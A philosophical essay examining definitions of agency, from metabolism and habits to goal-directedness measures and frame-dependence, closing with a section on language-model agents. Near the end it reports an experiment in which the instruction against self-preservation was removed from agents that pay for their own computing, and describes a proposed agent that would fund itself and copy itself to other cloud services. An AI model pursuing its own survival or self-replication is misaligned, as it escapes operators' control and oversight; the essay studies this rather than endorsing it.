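Researchers call a system *precarious* if it must keep acting to continue existing. The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". A rock has no such goal because it lasts without doing anything. A machine's goals come from its users, so the same coffee machine can be broken for one purpose and fine for another.

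The main alternative derives norms from evolution. Ruth Millikan argues that a heart is supposed to pump because natural selection favoured hearts that did. Strangely, this implies that if a perfect copy of an adult formed by chance in empty air, nothing would count as its heart failing, because that heart would have no evolutionary history. On the organisational view, the copy's heart ought to pump because the rest of its body depends on it. This view seems better for defining agency, since we can examine a system's present organisation without knowing its ancestry.

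If a system's only norm were to stay alive, it could fail only once, by dying. Barandiaran and Egbert wanted to allow for recoverable failures, so they simulated a simple metabolism together with a mechanism that moves towards food. The system is viable in some states, while in others it is still alive but will tend to die unless its surroundings improve. They define the *normative field* as the change in environmental conditions that would bring the system back to its viable region.

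A similar idea applies to the creature that stores up to 3 units of energy. With 1 unit it can't look for food, but a gift of 1 more would put it back in its viability kernel. With 2 or 3 units it needs no help. The field is therefore 1 when the creature has 1 unit and 0 when it has 2 or 3.

On this definition, behaviour follows the norm if its effects are positively correlated with the field. Roughly, this means the system tends to obtain more of what it needs when it needs more, which a researcher could measure. The tremor would fail this test because its effects don't depend on what the patient's body lacks. Shivering and putting on a coat would both pass, so the test still doesn't separate them.

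A system can also have a norm that it does nothing to follow. *The Challenge of Normativity* (2025) gives the example of radiation, which people ought to avoid but can't sense. It also points out a gap that Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge in their own model. The metabolism determines what the system needs, but a separate mechanism steers the system towards food, so the system follows its norm blindly.

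*Adaptation from interactions between metabolism and behaviour* (Egbert, 2023) describes how an organism's needs could help to cause its behaviour, which would close this gap. An organism that is sensitive to its own metabolic health can keep doing the same thing while it is healthy and change its behaviour when it is not. A bacterium with this rule might escape from a poison it had no receptor for, because the poison would disrupt its metabolism.

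### Needs that are not goals

A condition for survival is not obviously a goal. A flame goes out without oxygen, but few people would say it ought to have oxygen or aims to get it. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, argues that non-living autocatalysis, in which a reaction's products speed up the same reaction, already has the defining features of self-producing systems. Those features therefore don't explain why organisms have purposes.

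*The Challenge of Normativity* discusses a more lifelike example. When experimenters apply about 26,000 volts to metal beads in a thin layer of oil, the beads form a branching tree. The tree repairs itself after damage, moves towards sources of charge and changes shape to get round obstacles. Researchers who study it suggest that it follows the norm "behave so as to persist". But its behaviour also tends to make it produce entropy faster. We could just as well say that faster entropy production is the goal and the tree is only a means, or that physics explains everything and there is no goal.

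Defenders can exclude the beads by requiring organisational closure, since the beads don't make one another. But they then have to explain why closure turns a system's needs into goals. The best answer is probably that a closed system has specialised parts, each of which can do its job well or badly. This explains why a heart can malfunction, but it doesn't show that a person is trying to keep her heart beating.

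Many goals, however, have little to do with survival. *Sensorimotor agency* makes this point about animals with rich sensory and motor lives, and argues that biological well-being can't be the only basis of their agency. People play chess and learn dead languages. Someone on hunger strike refuses food on purpose, and if survival were the only standard, her refusal would count as a failure even though it was what she meant to do.

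### Habits with norms of their own

Self-maintaining habits may account for some of these goals. Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition requires only that a system's regulation help maintain some of the processes that make up the system, and these can include social habits as well as chemical reactions.

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, simulate a robot whose habits maintain themselves. Its controller works as follows:

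1. It treats each combination of sensor readings and motor settings as a point in a space. A robot with one light sensor and one motor has a two-dimensional space.
2. As the robot moves, the controller records nodes. Each node stores a point, how the sensors and motors were changing there, and a weight.
3. When the robot comes back to a similar point, the nodes steer its motors in much the same way as before.
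4. Repetition strengthens the pattern, so the robot is more likely to do what it has done often and recently.

Egbert and Barandiaran compare this to a footpath worn across grass, which sustains itself much like the rut in the dirt road. Under some conditions, the robot settled into patterns of behaviour that sustained themselves through its controller, body and surroundings. Woolford and Egbert (2022), in *Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, call such habits precarious because each lasts only by continually recreating the conditions for its own performance.

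In *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, Egbert (2018) then applied the 2009 definition of agency to this kind of model. He argues that certain structures in the simulation are autonomous individuals and adapt to changes in their environment in ways that help them persist. The candidate for agency is thus a pattern in the robot's behaviour rather than the robot's body, which never repairs itself.

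Calling a single habit an agent seems as odd as calling the rut one. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, say that a single habit resembles a parasite more than a subject, and they too require a web of interdependent habits. For example, a chess player's evenings at the club, her friendships there and her reading might sustain one another. Playing badly could then matter to her way of life without affecting her health.

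Barandiaran and Rama also require goal-directed behaviour to start in relation to a goal, adjust to disturbances and obstacles, and end in a way that depends on whether it succeeded. They illustrate how a particular goal can fail with a party guest who wants ginger ale in a certain kind of glass. She needs both the drink and the glass, but she can look for the drink in the fridge, a shop or a café. If one place has none, she tries another, and if they all fail, she has to give up or pursue some larger goal in a different way. A robot that kept opening the same empty fridge would not meet the requirement, because it would not be adjusting to the obstacle.

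This is a good account of what it means to pursue a goal, but it places the self-maintenance of the whole web of behaviour at the top of the hierarchy, which brings back the earlier difficulty. When a man drowns while rescuing a stranger, his habits end with his life. He still adjusted his stroke to the current and tried another way to reach her, which seems enough to show that he had a goal, whether or not it served to maintain anything about him.

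### Starting from goal-directedness

Other researchers begin with goals and leave self-maintenance aside. A simple version of this approach defines a goal as an attractor, a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. Barandiaran and Rama object that the main goal of every living thing would then be to die, and that no system could ever fail, because wherever it ended up would count as its goal.

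Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, accept a broad definition of goal-directedness but deny that goal-directedness is the same as agency. A goal-directed system returns to its path after a disturbance (*persistence*) and finds the path from different starting points (*plasticity*). They explain both by a larger "field" that guides the system from outside. A dung beetle, for example, uses polarised light in the sky to walk away from a dung pile, where other beetles might steal its ball. When experimenters put shields on beetles' heads to block their view of the sky, the beetles couldn't find their way.

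On this theory, a rock falling down a well is also minimally goal-directed, because gravity guides it to the bottom. But it has almost no agency, since agency requires both the fields and the parts they guide to be inside the system. A person swept out to sea by a current and a person who swims out to escape noisy children both move away from the shore, but the second is acting, because her own wants control her muscles. Agency therefore comes in degrees, and even a hurricane has some, because its rotation directs the formation of its eye.

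Babcock and McShea conclude that a bacterium has more agency without a food gradient to guide it, even though it then wanders aimlessly and eventually starves. They point out that more agency need not be better for an organism. I think they confuse being guided with being controlled. A driver who shuts her eyes is no longer guided by the road, but she gains no control over where she goes. A food gradient guides the bacterium in a similar way, by giving it information it can use.

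In *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, Desmond (2023) gives a different reason for thinking that goal-directedness is not enough. A robot lawnmower pursues a goal, but its designer decided in advance how it would respond to each input. Natural selection may likewise have fixed much of what organisms do. Desmond therefore looks for cases in which an organism has conflicting goals, its inherited responses don't settle which should prevail, and the organism resolves the conflict itself.

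Suppose a gazelle is feeding when a lion approaches. It can't both eat and run, and which is better depends on how hungry it is, how fast it can run and whether it has young nearby. The gazelle may move a little way off to see whether the lion follows. Desmond calls this deliberation, although it needn't involve conscious thought. A rock balanced on a ridge doesn't deliberate, because the wind determines which side it falls on. A purely random choice wouldn't count as deliberation either, which would exclude the lamp's flashes.

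It is hard to tell when selection has left a decision to the organism. Desmond notes that *E. coli* is often strongly attracted to substances that do little for its growth, and only weakly attracted to some highly nutritious ones. Desmond leaves open whether the bacterium is weighing its options in its own way. Selection could still explain the attraction to less nutritious substances, since they may be a sign of richer food nearby, and moving towards them may help bacteria spread to new places.

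Requiring several goals also seems too strict. Someone running out of a burning building may have only one goal, and she is clearly acting. Weighing goals is better treated as evidence of sophisticated agency than as a requirement for agency.

### Any behaviour fits some goal

All these accounts need a way to tell whether a system has goals and, if so, what they are. Watching the system is not enough to tell. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we could say a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or even of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We could also say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so.

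Computer scientists face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and always goes left. This is optimal if going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns 0. It is also optimal if both earn 0, because then neither choice is better. A reward of zero everywhere is therefore consistent with any behaviour by any system.

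One remedy is to prefer simple goals. If a mouse finds the cheese in ten different mazes, "get the cheese" is a much shorter explanation than a list of ten unrelated destinations. But simplicity isn't enough, because a reward of zero everywhere is even simpler. We also need to ask how much a proposed goal helps us predict what the agent will do.

### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns this idea into a number called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. A tester calculates it in three steps:

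1. Choose a possible goal, and give each outcome a utility. In the paper's example, a mouse gets +1 if it obtains the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
2. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the most random way of behaving that achieves it. This uses the goal but assumes no other pattern in the behaviour.
3. Use each of these as a prediction of what the mouse will do, and keep the one that predicts best. The score is its advantage over guessing that all options are equally likely.

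For a single decision, the score in bits is

max over predictions of the average of [log₂ q + log₂ n],

where q is the probability that the prediction gave to the option the mouse took, and n is the number of options.

Suppose that the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and that the mouse can smell which. If it goes to the cheese nine times in ten, the best prediction gives a probability of 0.9 to the side with the cheese. The score is

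0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + log₂ 2 = 0.53 bits.

We can do the same for other mice and other goals.

| What the mouse does | Goal: get the cheese | Goal: be on the left | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Goes to the cheese nine times in ten | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Goes left or right at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 1 | 0 | 0 |

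The last column solves the problem of zero reward. The assumption that the mice have no preference is compatible with everything they do, but it never improves a prediction, so it always scores 0.

The mouse that avoids the cheese scores 1 bit because the measure is never negative. It indicates whether a mouse's success or failure at getting the cheese is likely to be accidental, and a mouse that avoids the cheese every time isn't doing so by accident. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that someone might prefer to give this mouse a negative score, which would make sense if we wanted to know whether it was pursuing the cheese and not just responding to it.

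The measure still depends on which goals we try. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 for one goal and 1 for another, and any mouse with a fixed rule gets the maximum score for the goal of following that rule. Favouring simple goals helps here, because for most complicated rules this goal would take as long to state as the behaviour itself.

The score for one decision with n options can't exceed log₂ n bits, so a system with only one option always scores 0. A rock in a well can only fall, so treating "reaching the bottom" as its goal doesn't improve our prediction. If we wrongly listed "rise" as a second option, the rock would score 1 bit. As with empowerment, we have to establish what the system can do before we calculate its score.

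The solar lamp's goal at each step can be defined as ending the step with some charge left. With 1 unit of charge, it always charges, which scores 1 bit. With 2 or 3 units, charging and flashing are both safe, and if the lamp is equally likely to do either, it scores 0. In the long run it then has 1 unit on a fifth of its steps, so it averages 0.2 bits per step. By this measure, the lamp has a weak tendency to keep itself charged, even though its flashes serve no purpose.

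### Is this a fourth criterion?

We could identify which systems last and can make a difference without referring to goals, but we need goals to explain why the patient acts when she reaches for a cup and not when her hand shakes.

Self-maintenance is not enough for agency either. We can imagine a cell that repairs itself while its flagellum, the filament that propels it, turns at random. The cell would have norms, a stable identity and several directions in which it could swim, but its swimming would be no more an action than a tremor is.

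I think a definition of agency needs a modest fourth criterion: at least some of a system's behavior must depend on what that behavior would bring about. A researcher can test this by intervention. If she moves the cup, the patient's reach changes direction but her tremor continues as before. If she moves the food, a normal bacterium changes course and the cell with the random flagellum does not. A single goal is enough, and it needn't be survival.

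A thermostat also passes, since it responds when someone opens a window. Requiring that the goal be the system's own would exclude the thermostat, but it would also exclude a courier, who acts when she delivers a parcel even though her employer chose the destination. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms that come partly from outside, as social norms do, as long as the individual adopts them and is affected by success or failure. A courier who fails to deliver may lose her job, but a thermostat is unaffected if the room stays cold.

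The lamp passes even this stricter test, because it stops working permanently if it doesn't stay charged. Anyone who wants to exclude it must appeal to organisational closure, or to some aspect of trying that none of these measures detects.

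## Whether agency depends on who describes the system

To test a thermostat for agency, a researcher must first decide where the thermostat ends, which of its states are actions, how long to wait for their effects and which goals to try. Two researchers who decide differently may get different results from the same thermostat. If neither set of decisions is better, perhaps nothing is an agent in itself, and whether a system counts as one depends only on how somebody has chosen to describe it.

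### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett came close to this view. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. In the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. In the *design stance*, we assume that it will do what its designer built it to do, which is how most people predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as having beliefs and desires, and expect it to do whatever would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. A decent player who assumes that a chess computer wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen, though hardly anyone could predict its next move from its circuits.

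On Dennett's view, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* explains, we are justified in ascribing mental states to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. For example, if we say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 18 degrees and believes that it is colder, we can predict that it will turn the heating on. Which mental states we ascribe is not a matter of taste, because some predict behaviour better than others. Someone who assumed the thermostat wanted to save money would wrongly expect the heating to stay off on a cold night.

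But how useful it is to attribute desires to a system depends on who is predicting its behavior. An engineer who knows that a thermostat's metal strip bends in the cold and closes a switch gains nothing by assuming that the thermostat wants to keep the room warm, while a child who doesn't know how it works might gain a little. It would be odd if the thermostat were an agent for the child but not for the engineer. Dennett's defenders can reply that the pattern in the thermostat's behavior exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions.

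Behaviour can also be a misleading guide to agency. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that a thermostat's responses make it look like an agent, although most people would deny that it is one. It also argues that outside constraints can hide a capacity to act, so that a person strapped to a bed may behave much like a sack of flour.

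### Moving the boundary

Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. They adapt Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, requiring an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust its actions to what it encounters. A frame consists of four commitments that determine whether a system meets these conditions, and Abel and colleagues treat the choice of each commitment as arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a proof and a mathematical definition of frames for later work.

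In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holding a stick can treat it as part of herself or as part of the world. The same problem arises for a learning program. We could draw its boundary around its random number generator and whole neural network, or around only the network's last few layers. The best policy for the program can depend on which boundary we choose.

A thermostat that controls a unit able to warm or cool a room by 4 degrees in an hour illustrates the effect. The room is at 14 degrees and the dial is at 18, so the thermostat signals the unit to heat and the room reaches 18. If the dial were at 10, the thermostat would signal the unit to cool and the room would fall to 10.

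Suppose we apply two tests. First, we measure the system's choice capacity over the next hour, keeping its construction fixed but letting its goals vary, as suggested earlier. Then we swap the wires so that each signal has the opposite effect, and see whether the system changes what it does.

| What we count as the system | Choice capacity over what lies outside | Does it adapt when we swap the wires? |
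|---|---|---|
| Strip and switch | 0 bits | No |
| Strip, switch and dial | 1 bit | No |
| Strip, switch, dial and householder | At least 1 bit | Yes |
| Strip, switch, dial, unit and room | 0 bits, if no heat escapes | The wires and the room are now inside |

In the first row, the dial is part of the surroundings, so the system can send only one signal at 14 degrees. In the second, the dial setting is the system's own goal, and the dial's two settings lead to different temperatures. The householder adapts because she soon finds that she has to turn the dial down to make the room warmer. The rows describe the same house and differ only in what we count as part of the system and what we hold fixed.

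However, the householder would pass by herself, and a system consisting of her and a teapot would pass too, so the third row doesn't show that the thermostat is an agent in some frames. One way to check what each part contributes is to remove it and test the rest. If the thermostat is removed, the householder can still open a window or light a fire, whereas the thermostat without her keeps sending the wrong signal.

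Kenton and colleagues reach a similar result with a thermostat. An installed thermostat fails their test, as explained earlier. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. They think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This explains well why thermostats are so well suited to keeping rooms warm, but the designers adapt rather than the thermostat.

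The difference between the first two rows is harder to dismiss, because we could reasonably assign the dial to either the thermostat or the householder. It is attached to the thermostat, but only the householder turns it.

### Source of action and adaptivity

Abel and colleagues think a bird flapping its wings is the source of that movement, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall, because the energy comes from the ball and its operator. In less obvious cases, we need a causal model to identify the source, and the answer depends on which variables we include. If a model leaves out a decision but includes its immediate effects, the method Kenton and colleagues propose will label those effects as decisions.

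Suppose our model contains the dial, the thermostat's signal and the temperature. When we swap the wires, the householder changes how she sets the dial, so the method identifies her setting as a decision. If we leave the dial out of the model, we see only that the thermostat's signal changes after the swap, so the method identifies that signal as the decision.

The larger model is better because it includes a cause that the smaller one omits, and that cause explains the smaller model's result. But there is no obvious point at which to stop adding detail. A model of every neuron in the householder's brain might contain nothing we could recognise as her decision about the dial. Kenton and colleagues accept that the level of detail may affect whether their method finds any agents.

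For adaptivity, Abel and colleagues cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. Our thermostat's signal changes with the temperature, but with the dial at 18 it always sends the same signal at the same temperature. It is therefore adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if its rule has to change.

This disagreement seems to be mostly about words. Both sides can accept that the thermostat responds to temperature and doesn't learn. They still have to decide whether agency requires learning or only responsiveness, but their decision doesn't change the facts about the thermostat. The same distinction matters for programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards gradually change how a program behaves. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished program, because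 the rule it follows no longer changes.

The remaining condition, having a goal, depends on a frame because any behaviour fits some goal, as the previous section explained.

### Relative or arbitrary?

A passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres per hour through a train moving at 100. Her velocity is 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. It depends on the frame of reference but isn't subjective, since everyone who measures it in the same frame should get the same number. We can convert her velocity relative to the train into her velocity relative to the ground by adding 100. Some quantities, such as how quickly she approaches another passenger, don't depend on the frame.

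Some choices in measuring agency are equally harmless. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that its score stays the same if we rescale the utilities, so a thermostat can get 1 point for success and −1 for failure, or 2 and −2, with the same result. A simpler method lacks this property. With 1 and −1, it would predict that the thermostat sends the right signal 88% of the time. With 2 and −2, it would predict 98%, so a thermostat that is always right would appear more goal-directed.

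We can also convert between some measurements of choice capacity. For the robot arm discussed earlier, distinguishing directions ten times as finely adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If someone cuts the thermostat's wires, it has 0 bits of control over the room at any resolution or horizon.

Moving the dial across the boundary is different because no general rule converts the old result into the new one, so we have to measure again. Each result is still a fact about the house. The verdict becomes arbitrary if someone insists on a single one and chooses the boundary to get it.

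The argument for frame-dependence therefore establishes less than Abel and colleagues suggest. It shows that we have to choose a frame, but not that every choice is equally good. They leave open how to choose one.

A system can have more than one accurate description, but not every description is accurate, as an example from Kenton and colleagues shows. Some learning programs contain a *critic*, which estimates the reward for each action, and an *actor*, which takes the action the critic rates highest. A detailed model of such a program contains two agents with different goals, and a coarser model contains one agent pursuing reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both accurate. But if we model the critic as an agent and the actor as a mechanism, we will wrongly conclude that the program is not trying to influence its reward.

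### The observer regress

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a real agent distinguishes itself from its surroundings. They contrast it with a "workplace" of a table, pen, paper, computer and lamp, which form a system only because someone finds it convenient to group them. The parts of a clock are at least joined together, but what belongs to it "as a clock" depends on the people who use it to tell the time.

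They take their main argument from Hans Jonas. He pointed out that people give artefacts their identity, so an artefact's identity depends on that of the people who remember and use it. Their own identity can't have the same source. It must be "owned by, not loaned to its subject". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a system is an agent only if an observer distinguishes it from its surroundings.
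2. An observer is itself an agent.
3. Each observer therefore needs another observer, and so on without end.
4. So there must be at least one agent that is an individual without anybody's help.

This regress is a serious problem if observers *make* things agents, because no observer could exist until another had already picked it out. It is harmless if they only *describe* agents. Someone has to weigh an apple to find out its weight, but the apple has that weight even if nobody ever weighs it.

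Abel and colleagues can avoid the argument because a frame doesn't require an observer. A passenger has a velocity relative to the train even if nobody measures it. Likewise, the thermostat fails to adapt relative to a certain boundary even if nobody draws that boundary. The argument is a bigger problem for Dennett, because he needs a description to be useful to someone. He could reply that a system is an agent if the intentional stance would help a suitable predictor, whether or not one exists. We would then need to specify the predictor, but we wouldn't need an endless series of them.

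The second premise is also open to doubt, because a computer program could search through possible boundaries and report one without being an agent in any demanding sense. Its programmer would have chosen what it searches for, but that choice again concerns how we find the boundary, not what makes the thing on one side of it an agent.

Even if the regress argument fails, Barandiaran and colleagues identify an important difference between a cell and a thermostat. A cell's reactions produce its membrane, and its organisation determines which outside chemicals can feed or harm it. A researcher chooses to look for organisational closure, but the cell's chemistry determines what she finds. A thermostat has no organisational closure, so she can't use closure to decide whether the dial is inside or outside the system's boundary.

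*Situated Agency* (McGann, 2014) takes a similar position on human action. Observers' interests and skills affect what they notice, and people usually act under several personal and social norms at once, so a single description is rarely complete. But the norms that apply in a situation limit which descriptions make sense. McGann also points out that individuals may overlap. If a person and an institution she belongs to were both agents, we wouldn't have to choose between them.

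Ohmura and colleagues agree that a system that determined its own boundary could end the regress. But they focus on how an act begins, because even a system with a perfectly clear boundary might only react to what happens to it.

### Choosing the most informative boundary

Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing a frame. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary, timescale and starting conditions that give a system the most semantic information, meaning the information it needs to continue existing. A computer could then search for agents. They leave the details, including which of their measures to maximise, for future work.

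One of these measures concerns information that a system takes in while it operates. We find out how much of that information matters by scrambling what reaches the system from its surroundings. Suppose that there is frost on half of all nights and that a thermostat turns on the heating whenever it detects frost. If we scramble its readings, the heating comes on during a random half of nights and the pipes freeze on a quarter of all nights, but the thermostat survives whether or not we scramble them.

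If we draw the boundary around the thermostat, the system takes in no semantic information, but if we draw it around the house and say that the house fails when its pipes freeze, the system takes in 1 bit per night. The rule therefore favours the house, which few people would call an agent. Two such houses in places with unrelated weather would together take in 2 bits, so the rule would favour treating them as one system, much as adding a distant light switch raised the measures of individuality discussed earlier. Dividing the total by the number of individuals would require us to know already how to count them.

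### Choosing the most predictive description

Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, extends Dennett's intentional stance by treating "agent" as a kind of compression. Researchers replace a long description of a system with a short one about its goals or memory, and keep the short one if it lets them predict the system's behavior well enough for their purposes.

Hallgren's main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest route through a maze to food. A control theorist can model it with an equation for each tube:

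rate of change = α × (target density − present density) + β × (sum of differences from neighbouring tubes)

The constants α and β determine how strongly the tube corrects its error and how much material flows between neighbours. The model stores only the present state. Cognitive scientists would probably deny that the slime mould is an agent, because it has no mental representation of the maze. Developmental biologists might describe its regions as pursuing local goals, while computer scientists might describe the whole organism as a search algorithm.

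Hallgren concludes that such models reflect what each modeller wants to predict rather than inherent properties of the system. But some of the models' predictions conflict. The control theorist's model implies that the slime mould won't improve with practice, and a researcher could test this by putting the mould through the maze again. If everyone agreed on the results of all such experiments, they would disagree only about how to use the word "agent".

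Predictive gain also depends on which description we compare against. Suppose our room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm each hour. Someone guessing the thermostat's signal has 1 bit of uncertainty, which they can remove by knowing that the thermostat "wants" 18 degrees. Knowing how the strip bends removes the same uncertainty, so the goal adds nothing to the mechanical description. After we swap the wires, the mechanical description still works, but anyone who expects the thermostat to find another way to reach 18 degrees will be wrong.

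Kenton and colleagues give a related reason not to rely on compression alone. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, we could describe it briefly as having the goal of stopping the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. Compression is also of little use for very simple systems. A device with two possible inputs and two possible outputs has only four possible rules, and 2 bits are enough to specify any of them, so a goal can hardly make the description shorter.

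### Discovering agents by experiment

The method proposed by Kenton and colleagues tests whether a system would adapt. For each variable in a model, they add a *mechanism*, the rule by which it depends on its causes. DeepMind (2022) explains the basic experiment: change one thing, hold everything else fixed, and see whether another responds. Applied to the householder, the procedure would look like this:

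1. **Choose the variables.** These might be the dial setting, the room temperature and her comfort.
2. **Change one mechanism and look for a response in another.** When we swap the wires, she changes her rule for setting the dial. This is evidence of a causal link from the wiring to her rule.
3. **Check whether she adapts for the sake of an effect.** We disconnect the dial and then change which temperatures she finds comfortable. If this no longer affects how she sets the dial, she was setting it for its results, so the setting is a decision.
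4. **Check what she wants for its own sake.** We give her heated clothing that keeps her comfortable at any temperature. If she stops responding to changes in the wiring, temperature was only a means, and comfort was the goal.

The thermostat fails at step 2, because its own rule stays the same.

Kenton and colleagues work through an example with a mouse on ice. The mouse ends up on the side it chooses with a probability of 0.75, and there is a 0.9 chance that the cheese is on the right. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

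(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. When an experimenter changes the chance that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these figures swap. A mouse that has learned about the change will go left. The experimenter must therefore allow enough trials for it to learn, which makes the horizon part of the test.

The method provably identifies the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond in the best possible way and that the experimenter can make the necessary changes to every mechanism. People and animals often don't respond in the best possible way. The method can also merge agents that share a goal, such as a person and a robot that helps her.

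Researchers also have to choose the method's variables. Kenton and colleagues advise them to include only variables they know how to measure and change, and to make sure that no variable's value rules out a value of another. For example, a model shouldn't contain a room's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, because nobody can change one without the other. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* adds that researchers have to label by hand which variables are mechanisms, and that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer.

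This is still the most useful of the three rules because it lets researchers find mistakes in a frame. If they suspect a model has left out the real decision-maker, they can add a variable and repeat the experiment.

### What "operational" can still promise

We can apply an operational definition of agency to a thermostat only after we have said what the thermostat includes. Bridgman already required scientists to specify their procedures, and that includes stating the system's boundary and the time horizon. A researcher could report that, with the dial inside the boundary and a horizon of one hour, the thermostat has 1 bit of control over the room and doesn't adapt when someone swaps the wires. Another researcher could check this result even if she rejected the definition of agency used to produce it.

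Repeating the tests with other reasonable frames also helps show which results depend on the frame. Our thermostat never adapts to the swapped wires by itself, whether or not we count the dial as part of it. But its choice capacity is either 0 bits or 1, depending on whether we include the dial, so anyone who reports that figure has to say which frame they used.

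## Language-model agents under the three criteria

A large language model is a program that takes in text and calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It produces whole answers by repeating this calculation. Software companies now sell "agents" built on such models, which browse websites, run code and work on a task for hours. Being called agents doesn't mean they meet the three criteria. As with the thermostat and its dial, we first have to say what we are testing.

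### Four candidates

- **The weights:** the billions of fixed numbers that training produces.
- **A session:** the model running on one conversation or task.
- **The whole system:** the model together with its instructions, memory files and tools.
- **The character:** the helpful assistant, or any other personality that the model's output expresses.

Hardware would be a poor fifth candidate, because servers in New York, Texas and California may compute successive parts of one conversation, while a single chip may work on many conversations at once (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026). *Where is the Mind?*, which describes these cases, is about which candidate could be a mind, but anyone testing for agency has to choose from much the same list.

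The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists through a session, because he thinks only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a cache and uses them at each new step. When Meta's Llama 3 70B predicts a token after 100 earlier ones, it uses 64,000 links to the cache, each carrying 128 numbers.

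Some of these results work like a plan. When a user asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", an internal state for "rabbit" appeared before the model began the new line. If another model took over halfway through that line, it would receive the words but not the state, and it might aim for a different rhyme. This is a good reason to treat a change of model as the end of a session, even if the user doesn't notice the change.

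We can also count characters either as one assistant per conversation or as a single assistant that appears in all conversations. Beckmann and Butlin take both options seriously.

### The case against self-maintenance

Xabier Barandiaran, who helped write the 2009 definition of agency, later applied it to ChatGPT. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, conclude that language models fail two of its conditions and partly fail the third:

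- **Individuality.** People and machines outside the model make it and keep it running, and its own activity doesn't even affect it.
- **Norms of its own.** Its designers choose the measure of error that guides its training, and it runs no risk of breaking down if it does badly.
- **Being the source of the interaction.** It only responds to prompts. But its output becomes part of its next input, so with added memory and tools it can partly steer itself.

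They compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and gets by on notes to himself.

The point about individuality applies most strongly to the weights, which a conversation doesn't change and which last without doing anything, like a rock. But a session's output affects the rest of the session, and a system that writes to its memory changes its own later behavior. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves find it hard to say which part of ChatGPT is the system.

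*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also objects that AI systems' standards of success come from outside them. But the courier example showed that someone can act on a goal another person chose. A better question is whether the system has anything to lose, and researchers have since tried to build systems that have something to lose.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents memory files, internet access and a way to receive payments, and ran them for about twelve weeks without assigning them any tasks. Each call to the language model reduced an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out of money counted as dead.

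No agent earned enough to keep running beyond its initial balance of $600, which lasts 40 days at $15 a day, so the researchers gave them an allowance of that amount. On the 85th day, a stranger paid $5, enough for eight hours at that rate, for a book of essays that an agent called sami had compiled and published. This was the first money any of the agents had earned without a task from the researchers.

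This budget differs from hunger because an agent spends money only when it runs. An agent that never ran again would keep its balance indefinitely, much as a dormant spore survives without metabolism. Most of what the agents did therefore brought them closer to "death", and they extended their lives mainly by saving. For example, sami at first woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

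The agents' files are better evidence of self-maintenance. Each agent writes notes about its identity and how to behave, reads them whenever it starts up, and revises them, so it produces something that its later activity depends on. If we scored each part separately, as López-Díaz and Gershenson recommend, these notes might score highly, but the weights and the server would score zero. Masumori and colleagues say they have achieved neither organisational closure nor autopoiesis.

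The researchers also removed the original software's instruction not to pursue self-preservation and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". Self-initiated activity then rose steeply, but other changes happened during the same period, so the effect of the new wording is unclear. The change matters for judging whether survival was the agents' own goal, but not for judging whether their activity helped them survive.

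*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a more independent system that would earn money online, pay for its own computing and copy itself to other cloud services. It says today's agents typically still depend on a human operator for resources. If such a system worked, it would maintain itself at least as well as a flame does, because its activity would bring in the resources it runs on.

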